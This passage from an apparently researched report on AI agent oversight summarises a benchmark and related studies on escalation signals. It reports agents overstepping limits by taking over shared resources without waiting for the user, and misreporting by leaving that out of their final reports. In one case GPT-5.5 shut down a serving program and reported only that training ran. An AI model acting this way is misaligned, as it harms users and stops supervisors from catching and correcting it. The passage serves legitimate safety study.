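Of the runs in which the agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user could decide in 65.6% and left the decision to the user in 19.4%. When agents deliberately took over a resource and succeeded, 31.9% of their final reports mentioned neither the conflict nor what they had done about it. In the graphics processor case, GPT-5.5 shut down the program that was serving users and reported only that training was running, so a supervisor who read only that report would have had no reason to override the agent.

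Adding a sentence telling agents that they were in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work reduced deliberate interference by 6.9 percentage points, to about 50%. Telling agents that they could stop local processes if necessary raised interference by 7.7 points. Neither sentence made much difference to how often agents recognised the conflict, so the instructions mainly affected what they did after recognising it.

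These results support Besanson's view that a hard constraint should never exist only in an agent's instructions. Xie and colleagues recommend technical limits on what agents can change, such as narrower permissions and separate environments for different tasks. The risk-adaptive access and automated containment described in earlier sections could apply such limits from outside the agent.

The rates do not show how often agents cause such damage in ordinary use, because every case was designed to contain a conflict. Most combinations also ran only once per case. Another language model judged whether interference was deliberate, though it was right in 49 of the 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand. Above all, the existing task was a program or a booking with no agent defending it, so the benchmark does not show what would happen if a second agent did.

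### Whether disagreement is a useful signal

Systems with several agents often escalate a case when the agents disagree. This helps only if disagreement is more common in the cases that need a person. Agents given opposed instructions disagree about almost everything, so their disagreement is a weaker sign that a case needs a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts need human judgement, and the agents disagree on 98% of those and 90% of the rest. The system would escalate 904 alerts, of which only 49 (5.4%) need a person. This is barely better than the 5% that random selection would give.

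Agents with the same instructions and the same underlying model may instead make the same mistake. Xie and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which one model handled the same case in two harnesses. The two runs differed on whether to interfere in 17.9% of pairs. Agents interfered in about 58% of runs in either harness, so both must have interfered in roughly 49% of pairs. Escalating cases only when the two runs disagreed would have caught only about a quarter of the pairs in which at least one agent interfered.

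Arguments between agents can still be useful when the disagreement itself is uninformative. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate. Because the researchers had assigned the opposing answers, the judges learned from the arguments rather than from the fact that the models disagreed. But each question had a correct answer, unlike a choice between a breach and an outage.

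Letting agents talk until they agree is less promising. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found on seven language benchmarks that a simple majority vote accounted for most of the improvement usually credited to debate among models. Its mathematical model implies that discussion alone does not make the agents more accurate on average. If discussion still makes them agree more, errors remain with less disagreement to reveal them. A system that uses disagreement as a trigger should therefore record each agent's answer before the agents see one another's.

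Selective escalation works better when designers first test the confidence signal against human judgements. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) concerns language models that judge which of two answers people would prefer. A model imitates several human annotators, and the method uses agreement among the imitations as its measure of confidence. It sets a confidence threshold using cases with known human preferences, then passes cases below the threshold to a stronger model. On a set of comparisons where GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80% agreement while still judging almost 80% of the cases. The guarantee depends on new cases resembling those used to set the threshold, and attackers on a network may deliberately make them different.

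Agents with opposed roles could provide a better signal if they reported facts separately from recommendations. If their estimates of the probability of an intrusion differed, someone would need to examine the evidence. If only their recommendations differed, the decision would need to go to someone with the authority to accept a breach or an outage. The estimates should come from different models, and preferably from different sensors, to reduce the shared errors described in the first section.
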